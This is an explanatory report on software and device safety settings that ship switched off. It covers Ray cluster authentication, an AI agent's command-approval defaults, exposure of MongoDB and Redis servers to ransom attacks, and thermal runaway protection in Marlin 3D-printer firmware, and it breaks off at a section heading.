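# Safety left to the user's settings in open-source releases, from printer firmware to self-hosted AI agents

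## What it means to leave safety to the user's settings

Many open-source programs work as soon as they are installed but can do harm until the user changes a setting. One example is Ray, which spreads machine-learning work over a group of computers (a cluster). According to Ray's documentation, if a user of release 2.59 starts a cluster over several machines without first creating an access token, a kind of shared password, the cluster runs jobs without requiring credentials. GitHub's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), a security advisory on an earlier release, warns that an attacker who can reach such a cluster over the network can execute any code on it. To turn on token authentication, the user has to create the token, copy it to every machine and set the variable RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token".

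A setting's default is the value it has unless the user changes it. Software is secure by default when it ships with its protective settings on, and they stay on unless someone deliberately turns them off. Secure defaults matter most for self-hosted software, which runs on a computer the user controls rather than on the developer's servers. For example, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, manages authentication automatically for users of its hosted version, but people who run Ray themselves have to manage their own.

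Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, traces the idea to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that a system should refuse access unless some stated condition permits it. Developers often do the opposite, according to *CWE-1188*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. They want the product to be as open and easy to use as possible on the first day, and they assume that an administrator can or should tighten it later. If the administrator never does, the product stays insecure.

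### Settings, bugs, misuse and inherent danger

A hazard left to configuration is a danger in a tool as released that the user could remove or reduce by changing a setting. The closest official definition is MITRE's, which covers insecure defaults that the maker expects the installer to change. That definition concerns security, meaning protection against deliberate attack. "Hazard left to configuration" also covers safety in Ruohonen's sense, meaning protection against unintended harm to people's health, such as harm from a heater that overheats without being attacked.

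A bug is different because no setting fixes it, and the user has to wait for a corrected version. In practice, people disagree about whether a problem is a bug or a matter of settings. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that a remote attacker can run code through the interface where Ray accepts jobs. The entry is marked "Disputed". The vendor, Anyscale, considers the report irrelevant because its documentation tells users to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network. Ray had no built-in login to switch on at the time, so users could protect it only from outside the program, with a firewall or something similar. Release 2.52.0 added a token check in November 2025, which Anyscale described as the first built-in authentication for Ray's dashboard and internal interfaces. The check was off by default, and GitHub's advisory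 then listed that default as a vulnerability.

OpenClaw is a self-hosted AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its makers use a different test. By default, OpenClaw may run commands on its owner's machine without asking for approval. Its documentation calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", on the assumption that a single trusted person operates it. Whether a setting would reduce the danger is a better test than such labels, because it doesn't depend on what the maker intended.

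Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, because a safe default barely slows a user who wants to cause harm and can change the setting. Careless use is different, and European Union law on machinery expressly covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. Some dangers are inherent in what a tool does. A 3D printer's nozzle has to be hot enough to melt plastic, so it can burn a finger at any setting that still prints.

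### Three questions that sort the cases

Hazards left to configuration differ a good deal among themselves, and a remedy that suits one may be useless for another. Three questions separate them:

1. Does a safe setting exist, and what function does it cost?
2. Does the person who holds the setting also bear the harm, or do bystanders?
3. Does a change made by the original project reach the copies people run?

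The main drawback of Ray's safe setting is the extra work. Every machine, every client and any software that collects performance figures from the cluster needs the same token. Release 2.61 turns the token check on everywhere, so an operator who upgrades a multi-machine cluster has to distribute the token beforehand or the cluster will not start. The protection is also incomplete, because Ray sends the token in readable form unless the operator adds encryption, and tokens never expire.

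In other fields, the most restrictive setting can do more serious harm. Ruohonen cites work from healthcare in which staff sometimes have to get round access controls to save a patient's life, so a fully locked system would be dangerous. Switching off may also be unsafe for machines that move, and finding a safe setting can take as much engineering as the function it protects. A robot on the floor can stop when it detects an error, but a drone that stops its motors falls, so the designs Ruohonen reviews have it land, return home or open a parachute.

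How far one can rely on the user's caution depends on who bears the harm. An operator who leaves Ray open puts their own data and computing time at risk, so they have good reason to care once they understand the danger. The Mirai botnet, discovered in 2016, was a network of hijacked household and office devices, and Ruohonen uses it to show how one owner's insecure device can contribute to trouble for a whole society. The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice anything wrong. When the risk falls on other people, warning the owner appeals more to their conscience than to their self-interest.

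Upstream is the project that publishes the original code. Downstream is anyone who copies, packages or sells it. A fork is a separately maintained copy, which does not receive the original's later changes automatically. A default can change upstream, downstream or in a fork. Stanek (2017), in *Secure by default*, tested the encryption settings of twelve web and application servers, installed with as few changes as possible. All twelve refused the oldest protocols. Ten still accepted TLS 1.0, an outdated version of the encryption that protects web traffic, and one of those accepted nothing newer. Stanek also cautioned that the same version of a server can have different defaults when packaged for another operating system, so results for one package may not hold for another.

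A downstream copy is sometimes safer than the original. Red Hat, which packages Ray in a commercial product, adds a policy that isolates each cluster's network by default. Within a single project, one version can also be less safe than another. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw's gateway, the part that receives messages, listens only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The project's ready-made container images listen on the network instead. OpenClaw's *Security* page acknowledges this and advises adding authentication. A user who hears that OpenClaw is closed to outsiders by default may be running a container image that listens on the network.

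### The order of safety controls

Engineers who design machinery and weapons have long ranked removing a hazard above guarding against it, and guarding against it above warning about it. *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military systems, lists five measures in decreasing order of effectiveness. Designers should first choose a design or material that does not have the hazard. If they can't, they should alter the design to make accidents rarer or less severe. The third measure is to add engineered features that interrupt an accident as it develops, the fourth is to add devices that alert people to it, and the fifth is to use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard advises against relying on the fifth measure alone for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone. It also forbids engineers to record a hazard as eliminated because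 of training or warnings, however extensive.

The international standards body ISO (2003) explained the ranking in an earlier edition of its machinery standard. Protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, but guards may fail or people may bypass them, and users may not follow the instructions. The European Union's machinery regulation, as reproduced by the compliance publisher Certifico, makes the ranking legally binding by requiring manufacturers to apply the principles "in the order given".

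A setting's place in this order depends on its default. A protective setting that ships switched off is a procedure, the lowest rank, because it works only if the user reads about it, understands it and turns it on. If it ships switched on, it is a guard, because it protects even people who have never heard of it. Ray has been moving its token check from procedure to guard. In release 2.52.0, users had to turn the check on by following an instruction in the documentation. Release 2.59 turns it on for a cluster that a script starts on a single machine, and logs a warning when someone starts a cluster without it. From release 2.61, according to the development version of Ray's documentation, a cluster without a token will not start. The hazard remains even then, because an operator can still set the mode to "disabled" and receive a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run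 code on it.

Security agencies have reached much the same view of settings. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued with partner agencies in October 2023, criticises the hardening guide, a document listing what customers must change to make a product secure. Such guides can be hard to find, some assume an expert reader, and millions of customers each have to repeat the work. The agencies want makers to build the guide's advice into the defaults and publish a "loosening guide" instead. Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design* says this guide would explain what users may relax and at what risk. CISA compares this approach to cars, which come with a seat belt (a guard, in the engineers' terms) and a chime that sounds until the driver fastens it (a warning device).

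The ranking is persuasive, but for software it rests on less evidence than its authority suggests. Much of it depends on the belief that people leave defaults alone. They may do so because they lack the knowledge to change them, take the default for a recommendation, or fear that a change will break something. Some studies support this belief. In one that Ruohonen cites, 83.2 per cent of students had never changed their passwords. In another, participants were happy to use two-factor login when it was set up during registration, but would not set it up afterwards. Yet a study of wireless networks found that owners frequently changed the default configuration. Ruohonen concludes that many of the field's claims about behaviour amount to folklore. Strict defaults may also invite workarounds, and one of the reviewed papers found that developers introduced new vulnerabilities when they disabled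 security measures. How well a default works should therefore be measured for the tool in question.

### Why open source differs from a sold product

Both the military standard and CISA's guidance assume that somebody is in charge. Under the Department of Defense's rules, a named authority must accept each known risk before anyone is exposed to it, and for serious risks a user representative must also agree. The programme office then tracks hazards and accident reports for as long as the system is in service. CISA asks manufacturers to watch how their customers deploy the product and to correct it accordingly.

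An open-source project has little control over its software after release. Anyone may copy the code, alter it and pass it on, usually under a licence that disclaims the authors' liability. The project has no customer list, so it often cannot tell who runs its software, which version they have or what they changed. It also cannot write to the owners of a faulty version, as a car maker can, so it can only publish a new release and an announcement and hope that people see them. Even when a vendor can reach its customers, they may be slow to update. CISA notes that a significant number do not keep their systems current, in some cases because they fear that an upgrade will break what works. The person who installs the program accepts the risk on behalf of everyone it might affect, generally without knowing that there was a decision to make.

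Openness also has advantages. A distributor who dislikes a default can change it without asking permission, as Red Hat did for its own customers, and outsiders can inspect the code to see what a setting does. But anyone can also remove a safeguard, so an upstream project can at most make the safe configuration the easiest one to use.

### What evidence can measure

A claim that a remedy "worked" can mean that it reduced any of three things. The first is the number of unsafe copies, such as database servers that accept connections from anyone on the internet. The second is the number of copies that someone has attacked or that have failed. The third, which is the one that ultimately matters, is the number of people hurt or the amount of money lost.

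Unsafe copies are often the easiest to count, at least for software on the internet, because researchers can scan for them. Attacked copies are harder to count. Oligo Security's account of attacks through Ray's open job interface is titled *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*, covering the same research, reports that the researchers observed "hundreds". The two figures differ by perhaps a factor of ten, and both are for break-ins. Estimating the harm would also require knowing what the intruders took and what it cost the owners, which victims seldom publish.

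The severity scale in the Department of Defense's standard is a useful model for rating harm because it covers both injury and financial loss. A death or a loss of at least $10 million counts as catastrophic, while an injury that causes no lost workdays or a loss under $100,000 counts as negligible. Risk combines severity with probability. According to the standard, the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data, as it can for hardware.

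The three outcomes do not always change together. A new default might halve the number of open servers while attackers, who can search the whole internet quickly, still steal from every one that remains. Thousands of devices that lack a safeguard may run for years without injuring anyone. A fall in the number of unsafe copies is therefore good evidence that a remedy reached users, but weaker evidence that it prevented harm. Counts of published vulnerabilities are an even poorer guide, as CISA points out, because a high count can mean that people are looking carefully.

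### The tools compared

Six kinds of open-source release leave safety to the user in different ways. Database servers hold an organisation's records, and their settings control which computers may connect and whether they need a password. 3D printer firmware, the built-in software that controls the motors and heaters, can include a check that cuts the heating when the temperature readings stop making sense. Drone autopilots have settings for the checks that an aircraft must pass before its motors start. Insulin-dosing software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump of a person with diabetes, within limits that the person enters. Files for 3D-printed firearms contain designs for gun parts, and the hazard comes from the printed object. Self-hosted AI agents act on their owner's computer and accounts, and their settings control who can send them instructions and what they may read, change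 or run.

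## Defaults: what happened when database servers stopped accepting everyone

Database servers are a well-documented case of developers removing a dangerous default. Researchers counted open servers running MongoDB, a popular open-source database, from 2015 to 2026, both before and after the default changed.

### Why people keep a default

People may keep a default because they take it for a recommendation, because changing it takes effort, or because they never learn that they had a choice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants to measure the overall effect. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something, such as organ donation, with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to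 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. At that average, if 40 people in 100 sign up when they have to opt in, about 67 would stay signed up when they have to opt out.

The results varied widely around that average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of switching made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that too few of the experiments varied it to be a good test.

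The experiments mostly concerned shopping, health and the environment, and there are reasons to expect both weaker and stronger effects in software. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that default effects shrink when people take longer to decide, so they may be weaker for an administrator who spends days on an installation. Some users also have to change a safe default to do their job. For example, a database that accepts connections only from its own machine is useless to a website running on a different one. *Database security and defaults* (2017), a post about the RavenDB database, links to a question from a MongoDB user who found that the safe address "does not work" while the open one did. The post concludes that users will actively fight any protection they are given.

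On the other hand, people filling in a donor form see the choice, while someone installing a database may never open the settings file. People who don't know they have a choice might therefore keep software defaults more often than participants kept the defaults in the experiments. The 27-point average is good evidence that defaults matter, but it isn't a reliable forecast of what a new database setting will do.

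### How MongoDB closed its default

A server "listens" on a network address when it accepts connections that arrive there. Early versions of MongoDB listened on every address the machine had and did not ask for a password. This let a developer start work at once, and it did little harm on a laptop behind a home router. On a rented cloud server with a public address, any stranger who found the machine could read, alter or delete all the data.

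Older databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL had stricter defaults. They listened only locally and required some form of login, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a July 2015 post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The post traces the complaint about MongoDB to February 2012, when Roman Shtylman reported the open setting to the project. The developers took a little over two years to change it, at first only for some users.

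From version 2.6, MongoDB's official packages for the main families of Linux listened only on the loopback address, localhost, by default. People who installed the program in other ways still got a server that accepted outside connections by default, as did people who stayed on the 2.4 series, which was still receiving maintenance releases in April 2015. Version 3.6, released at the end of 2017, made localhost the default in the server itself. *Bind to localhost by default*, MongoDB's engineering ticket for the change, also specifies a message for anyone who starts the server without choosing an address, explaining that it is not answering outside connections and how to change that.

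Version 3.6 did not make passwords compulsory, so an owner who opened the server to the network without setting one was as exposed as before. MongoDB's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, acknowledged this, saying "we can't help you at that point" (quoted in Ottenheimer, *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, 2017). But he told The Next Web (2017) that if users did not deliberately turn on networking, "that entire method of doing ransomware goes away".

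### The ransom attacks of 2017

The attacks needed little skill. According to the security researcher Victor Gevers, quoted in Avery (2017), attackers scanned the internet for MongoDB servers and ran a script that deleted each database and left a ransom note. Some attackers copied the data first, but others only deleted it, so their victims got nothing back even if they paid.

In January 2017 the security company Rapid7 found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them already held for ransom. It also found 18,000 servers running Elasticsearch, a search and analytics program, with 58 per cent held for ransom. Rapid7 blamed default settings that had "tended to be wide open" to make experimenting easy. A second wave of attacks followed in September, and one group alone hit 22,000 MongoDB servers, according to Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB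 Databases*.

Victims paid little in ransom. Trend Micro cites a tally by Gevers and a fellow researcher, Dylan Katz, of 275 payments totaling about $110,000. Tens of thousands of servers were wiped, so most of the damage must have been lost data and the work of restoring it, though some victims lost nothing because their servers held only test data.

### Redis and Elasticsearch

The developers of Redis, a database that keeps its contents in memory for speed, chose a different kind of safe default. They had designed it for trusted networks, without a password. In 2016 they added "protected mode", which Redis's documentation dates to version 3.2.0. If the server listens on every address and has no password, it answers only programs on its own machine and sends everyone else an error message. Trend Micro's *More Than 8,000 Unsecured Redis Instances Found in the Cloud* (2020) points out that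 an administrator can still switch the mode off.

Many open Redis servers run versions that include protected mode. Censys' *Databases. EXPOSED!* (2022), a survey by a company that scans the internet, found 39,405 Redis servers without a password among 350,675 that were reachable. Censys concludes that most of the open servers ran versions with protected mode, but it dates the feature to version 3.0.0 and so counts 5,781 servers on a 3.0 release that probably lacked it. Excluding those, about 15,700 open servers among the ten most common versions ran version 3.2 or later. On 406 machines, Censys found some Redis servers with a password and others without, so the owners of those machines knew how to set one.

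By default, Elasticsearch has listened only on the loopback address since version 2.0 (October 2015) and has enabled passwords and encryption since version 8.0 (February 2022). Rapid7 found the 18,000 servers more than a year after version 2.0, so they must have been older installations or ones that their owners had opened.

### Counting open MongoDB servers

Counts of MongoDB servers measure different things. Shadowserver, a foundation that scans for insecure systems, sends each server two requests. The first checks whether MongoDB is reachable. The second requests a list of databases, which the server returns only if nobody has set up a password. Here, a server is "reachable" if it passes the first check and "open" if it also returns the list.

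The early counts are of open servers. *SoK: An Analysis of Protocol Design* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues) reports more than 40,000 in February 2015. For later years, *NoSQL security* (Nikiforova, Daskevics and Azeroual, 2023) collects figures for "accessible" databases, which may include some with passwords. The most recent figures come from a Shadowserver scan reported in CyberInsider's *Over 87,000 MongoDB instances remain exposed to MongoBleed attacks* and from *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), written for the security vendor Flare.

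| Date | Reachable | Open | Held to ransom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | not given | over 40,000 | not given | Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues |
| July 2015 | not given | nearly 30,000 | not given | Shodan |
| December 2015 | not given | at least 35,000 | not given | Shodan |
| January 2017 | about 56,000 | not given | about half | Rapid7 |
| 2018 | 54,000 | not given | not given | Nikiforova and colleagues |
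| 2020 | about 47,000 (implied) | not given | over 22,000 | Nikiforova and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 78,725 | not given | not given | CyberInsider |
| January 2026 | over 200,000 | about 3,100 | 1,416 | Morag |

The number of open servers seems to have fallen by more than 90 per cent in eleven years, but the danger to each remaining one has hardly changed. Attackers had taken about half of the servers in the 2017 count, nearly 47 per cent in 2020 and 46 per cent of the open ones in 2026. The proportion is similar for other databases. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) reports a five-year study that tracked 65,907 exposed systems of several kinds, 30,515 of which had been hit by ransom attacks.

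These proportions probably understate the risk, because some owners take a wiped server offline before anyone counts it. Van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues (2025) set up decoy servers for *All your (data)base are belong to us*, and attackers reached them within 14 hours. Morag suggests that some of the 1,684 open servers without a ransom note belonged to owners who had paid, but this is a guess. Some could equally be decoys, new servers or empty ones.

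Horowitz's prediction was too optimistic for databases as a whole. Van Liebergen and colleagues counted 6,000 newly compromised servers in March 2024, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Their figures include databases with weak passwords as well as those with none, so making one product accept only local connections could not have stopped all of these attacks.

### Which part of the risk a default changes

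A simple formula separates the causes. For a program with an open default:

Expected compromises = installations × share keeping the default × share reachable × share attacked

When the project switches to a safe default, the second factor becomes the share of users who undo it without adding a password. The numbers below are invented. "Reachable" means no firewall stands between the server and the internet.

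| Invented case | Installations | Open setting | Reachable | Attacked | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open default | 100,000 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15,000 |
| Safe default | 100,000 | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4,000 |
| Open default, hosting firms add firewalls | 100,000 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3,000 |
| Safe default, attackers miss nobody | 100,000 | 10% | 80% | 100% | 8,000 |

The safe default cuts the share of servers with the open setting from 60 to 10 per cent. Compromises fall proportionally less, from 15,000 to 4,000, because people who undo a local-only setting usually do so to reach the server from elsewhere, so a larger share of the servers still set to open are reachable. Firewalls at the hosting firms would produce the same improvement without any change to the software, so a fall in compromises isn't enough to identify its cause.

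### Did the default cause the fall?

The first partial change did not reduce the number of open MongoDB servers. Shodan had expected the problem to solve itself as people moved to newer versions, but *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported that the number had risen by more than 5,000 since July 2015. The most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, which was supposed to listen only locally. Shodan suspected that users had upgraded the program but kept their old settings file. Some may also have installed version 3.0 without the official Linux packages and so never had the safe default.

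After version 3.6 made the change universal, counts of accessible servers fell slowly, from 54,000 in 2018 to about 47,000 in 2020. This decline is consistent with the default protecting new installations while old ones gradually disappeared, but several other causes could also explain it.

One of these is managed hosting. In September 2017 Ottenheimer was already recommending Atlas, MongoDB's own hosted service, as a way to avoid misconfigured servers. As customers moved there, fewer people would have run MongoDB themselves. But a decline in installations would be hard to reconcile with more than 200,000 reachable servers in 2026, unless many of those belong to hosting services.

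Hosting firms could also have closed off their customers' servers, and they can greatly change the number exposed. In *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, Fiebig, Feldmann and Petschick (2016) followed daily counts of exposed servers running Redis and of those running memcached, a similar program. In November 2015 the number of exposed memcached servers fell by 30,632 in about a day, mainly because of one large hosting firm. The researchers later wrote to the firm about its exposed servers. It fixed the problem by the end of February 2016, but the servers reappeared in early March.

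Another possibility is that attackers emptied the open servers and their owners then shut them down. This surely happened, but it is a weak explanation on its own because 54,000 MongoDB databases were still accessible in the year after the two major waves of attacks. Fear of attack can have a larger effect for a while. In late 2015, programming sites publicised a way to take over the machine behind an open Redis server. Fiebig, Feldmann and Petschick found that the number of exposed Redis servers then fell by 30,575 in two months, to less than a third of its peak. Redis had not yet introduced protected mode, so the default did not cause the drop. From January the number rose again by 109 a day, compared with 62 a day before the scare.

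Differences in scanning make all of these comparisons less certain. *Decoy Databases* (Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2025) reports that in spring 2024 Censys listed 150,000 MongoDB servers while Shodan listed 11,000. Less than two years later, Morag found more than 200,000, also using Shodan. MongoDB's popularity can't have grown eighteenfold in that time, so either Shodan's coverage or the way people searched it must have changed. Some of the fall in open servers is still almost certainly real, because scanning differences could explain all of it only if Shodan missed about nine in ten open servers in 2026 while finding more reachable servers than any other count here.

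The best reason to doubt that the default deserves most of the credit is that it only makes a server listen locally, which blocks outside connections but does not set a password. In 2026 about 98 per cent of the MongoDB servers that Morag could find from outside had some restriction on access, so somebody had opened them to the network and then protected them. The new default may have encouraged this by making owners stop and think, as Horowitz hoped, but publicity about ransoms, better installation tools and managed hosting would all have had the same effect. Comparing versions 3.4 and 3.6 on the same hosting firm's machines would be a fairer test than comparing totals from different years.

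The Redis figures give little support to the idea that a safe default is enough. The number of exposed servers peaked below 46,000 in 2015, and Censys found 39,405 open ones in 2022, six years after protected mode arrived. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) then found 59,725 open servers among the 79,664 that Shodan listed, and 182,137 on Fofa, another search engine. These figures show no drop in the number of servers open to attack, although the share that were open could have fallen if the total number of Redis servers grew over the same period.

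### How container images undo a safe default

Many people now install databases as container images, which are ready-made packages of a program and its settings. A container has its own private network and its own loopback address. If the database listens only on that address, even the computer running the container can't reach it in the usual way, so people who build images often set the database to listen on every address. This is harmless while the container stays closed to the outside. It becomes dangerous when the operator connects the database's port to the host computer's network, which takes one common setting, without having set a password.

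Morag searched Docker Hub, a public library of images, over three months and found 763 that set MongoDB to listen on every address. Most looked like personal experiments with a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. One person's change to a default can therefore reach thousands of people who don't know that MongoDB had a safer one. The search covered only one way of writing the setting, so the true number of such images is probably higher. The number of servers they have exposed is unknown, because it depends on how each operator ran them.

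NewsBlur, a service for reading news feeds, lost its data this way. According to *Yes, the network is hostile, even yours*, the company accidentally opened its MongoDB database's port to the internet while moving the database from an ordinary server into a container. Attackers held about 250 gigabytes of data for ransom. MongoDB's default had not changed, but the move cancelled its effect.

A default that ties network access to a password is harder to disable by accident. RavenDB's developers planned one for version 4.0, in which a server set to listen beyond its own machine would require either authentication or an explicit instruction to run without it. A container image that only opened the network would then fail to start, and its builder would have to disable a second protection on purpose. Builders sometimes do this. Redis's protected mode also depends on whether a password is set,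 and when Censys started the official Redis container image in 2022, it found protected mode switched off.

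## Inherited settings: fire protection in 3D printer firmware

A 3D printer comes with firmware that the manufacturer has already built and installed, whereas people who download a database choose where to get it, even if they accept its settings without looking. On many cheap printers, the firmware is a copy of Marlin, an open-source project that volunteers maintain. Marlin added a check against runaway heating in 2014, and its developers turned it on by default in 2015, but people were still finding printers without such a check in 2018.

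### How a loose sensor overheats a printer

A typical desktop 3D printer melts plastic in a small metal block and pushes it out through a nozzle. The block holds a heater and a thermistor, a sensor whose resistance changes with temperature. The firmware compares the sensor's reading with a target, say 200 °C, and switches the heater on and off to keep the block near that temperature. Many printers also heat the bed, the plate under the object.

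The printer becomes dangerous if the sensor slips out of the block. Marlin's *Update Thermal Protection Documentation* explains that the sensor then reports the room's air temperature, so the firmware keeps the heater on. According to *Understanding Thermal Runaway* (2025), from the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, the block can get far hotter than its target, soften the plastic parts around it and set fire to anything flammable nearby. Much the same happens if the heater falls out and the sensor stays in. The block cools, the reading drops, and the firmware sends more power to the loose heater.

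A broken sensor wire is easier to detect than a sensor that has come loose. The broken wire produces an impossible reading, and Marlin stops the printer when a reading leaves a fixed safe range. A loose sensor hanging in a 20 °C room gives a plausible reading, so the firmware can detect the fault only by tracking how the temperature changes over time.

### How Marlin's check works

alexborro (2014), in *Add "Thermal Runaway Protection" feature*, contributed the check on 30 June, after the sensor came off a friend's printer. For the nozzle it works like this:

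1. While the printer warms up, the check waits for the reading to reach the target, so a slow heater does not set it off.
2. After that, Marlin keeps track of the last moment when the reading was no more than 4 degrees below the target. This margin is called the hysteresis.
3. If more than 40 seconds pass without such a reading, Marlin turns off the heaters and motors and shows "THERMAL RUNAWAY" on the screen.
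4. The printer then does nothing until someone restarts it.

The bed has a margin of 2 degrees and a limit of 20 seconds.

In the timeline below, the 4 degrees and the 40 seconds are Marlin's, and the other numbers are invented.

| Time | What happens | Reading | Marlin's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Heating to 200 °C begins | 20 °C | Waits |
| 120 s | The nozzle reaches its target | 200 °C | Starts watching |
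| 600 s | The sensor falls out | 200 °C | None yet |
| 603 s | The reading falls below 196 °C | 195 °C | Starts counting, heater on |
| 643 s | The reading has been too low for 40 seconds | 60 °C | Shuts down |

If the reading had climbed back to 196 °C at 630 seconds, the count would have reset to zero. This reset keeps a passing draught from ruining a print.

The heater in this example may run at full power for 43 seconds after the sensor falls out. It took 120 seconds to warm the block by 180 degrees, so another 43 seconds would add at most about 65 degrees, and probably less because a hotter block loses heat faster. The block would peak below about 265 °C. A heater that has fallen out of its block would warm up much faster because no metal around it would absorb the heat, so a 40-second limit would leave a smaller safety margin.

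The 2014 check never started if the sensor was already loose when the print began, because the reading never reached the target. Marlin had a separate test for that fault. On 10 May 2015, Scott Lahteine, one of the project's main developers, put both checks under one switch in *Combine thermal runaway and watch-period*. He also gave the bed its own switch and kept the four numbers above. When someone sets a higher target for the nozzle, the reading has to rise by at least 4 degrees within 16 seconds or the printer halts. A later version of Marlin allowed 20 seconds.

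### From option to default

The check was off by default when it first appeared. To use it, an owner had to edit a settings file, rebuild the firmware and install it on the printer. Owners who turned on only the bed's check got no protection, because the code for the bed depended on the nozzle's setting.

The protection stayed off by default for ten months. Lahteine enabled it by default on 28 April 2015, according to the project's change log (Marlin, 2016). The next day, another developer turned it on for the bed in all of the project's ready-made configurations.

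Lahteine's May change also dealt with old Marlin settings files, a similar problem to the old MongoDB settings files that may have kept some servers open after an upgrade. If a Marlin file contained the earlier warm-up setting but lacked the new switch, the build stopped with an error message explaining what to add. This could help only people who upgraded.

At first, the new default was only in the development version. Marlin dates its next major release, 1.1.0, to 4 May 2017, and its release notes describe the protection as "enabled by default with tight margins for error". Test versions were available in the meantime, but a manufacturer that avoided them could have kept using the older code for two years.

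### Why buyers did not get the new default

A manufacturer typically adapts a copy of Marlin to its own motors and screen, compiles it and installs it on every printer of a given model. This copy is a fork, so Marlin's new default reached buyers only if the manufacturer adopted it. Even then, printers already sold kept their old settings until their owners installed an update.

Wanhao's Duplicator i3 Plus illustrates the problem of old code. One user compared Wanhao's published code with Marlin's history in *OctoPrint tells me that my printer's firmware lacks mandatory safety features*, a discussion on the forum of OctoPrint, a program for controlling printers from another computer. Wanhao's code matched the version of Marlin from around 9 February 2014, almost five months before alexborro's check existed. Changing Marlin's default could not have protected the owner of a printer with that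 firmware, because the firmware had no setting to turn on.

Some manufacturers reportedly turned off thermal protection in firmware that included it. andrivet (2018), in *[1.1.x] Add new capability to report if Thermal Protection is enabled*, proposed that Marlin tell a connected computer whether the protection was on, so that programs such as OctoPrint could warn owners. In the discussion that followed, OctoPrint's author, who posts as foosel, mentioned reports of printers that came with nearly unmodified Repetier-Firmware, a rival to Marlin, but with the protection disabled. She suspected that manufacturers turned it off because poor sensors set off false alarms. Her guess is plausible, because a false alarm ruins a print and leads to a complaint, while most printers without the protection never catch fire. Manufacturers therefore see the problems it causes more often than the fires it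 prevents.

Anycubic's Mega Zero V2 seems to have had the protection on its nozzle but not on its bed. TH3D, a shop that publishes its own printer firmware, found that the nozzle was protected. It then disconnected the bed's heater and set the bed to warm to 60 °C. The printer had not shut down more than 15 minutes later, and TH3D concluded that the bed's protection was off. The test shows that nothing checked whether the bed was warming up, but it does not quite prove that the bed had no runaway check, because in Marlin's May 2015 version that check also started only once the bed had reached its target temperature.

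Established brands may also have left thermal runaway protection off. In *Thermal Runaway Protection*, a post on Prusa's forum, kevin.b2 reported that it appeared to be disabled in the company's published firmware for the MK2. By July 2020, Prusa was among the makers that turned it on by default, according to O'Connell (2020) in *Thermal Runaway (3D Printer)*.

Buyers had little chance of finding out whether a printer had the protection. Some printers were sold under several names, so even a list of unsafe models was hard to use. According to OctoPrint's author, the Fabrikator Mini II was really a Malyan M100, and the Monoprice Mini Delta a Malyan M300. Firmware also changed within a model. She knew that Malyan's M150 and M200 lacked the protection, but one owner of a Monoprice Mini Select V2 reported that the printer stopped with a "Heating failed" error when its sensor came out of the block.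 The reliable test, which O'Connell describes, is to remove the sensor, start heating and see whether the printer stops within about a minute. Few people would try that on a new printer, and if the protection is missing, the test creates the hazard that the protection is meant to prevent.

### The Anet A8

The Anet A8 was a very cheap kit that became notorious for fires. According to Fabbaloo, Anet first shipped it without runaway protection and turned the protection on later.

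The Anet printer had other problems besides the missing check. In *Fire Safety for Anet 3D Printers*, a guide for owners dated 27 November, Kantor (2016) named two main causes of fires: a heater or sensor falling out of the block, and bed power connectors that could not safely carry the current the bed needed and could overheat and ignite. For the connectors, Kantor recommended stronger ones or an add-on board costing about $7. For the loose heater, Kantor advised owners to tighten the screw regularly, tape the block and consider installing Skynet, a firmware based on Marlin that included the check.

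Safe firmware for this printer was therefore free to anyone who knew about it. The Marlin project also kept a ready-made configuration for the A8, which the release notes for version 1.1.7 list as updated. But an owner had to learn of the danger, find the right firmware and install it in place of the old one. Repetier-Firmware's developer noted in the 2018 discussion that some users don't dare to update at all.

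An owner who did all this could still lose the protection. In March 2018 the electronics site Hackaday analysed a fire that badly damaged the A8 of a man it calls John. The heater had come out of its block and touched a plastic fan part, from which the fire spread. John had just replaced the main circuit board, and the stock firmware on the new one did not shut the printer down when heating failed to change the temperature reading. The add-on board he used for the bed made the connectors an unlikely cause. The fan part was not Anet's either, so the fire began with both the manufacturer's parts and the owner's.

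One reader replied that his own A8, running Marlin, had shut down that same day and that he then found the block and sensor loose. The two printers were the same model and had similar faults but ran different firmware, and only the one without the check burned, though this was not a controlled comparison.

### What the fire reports can support

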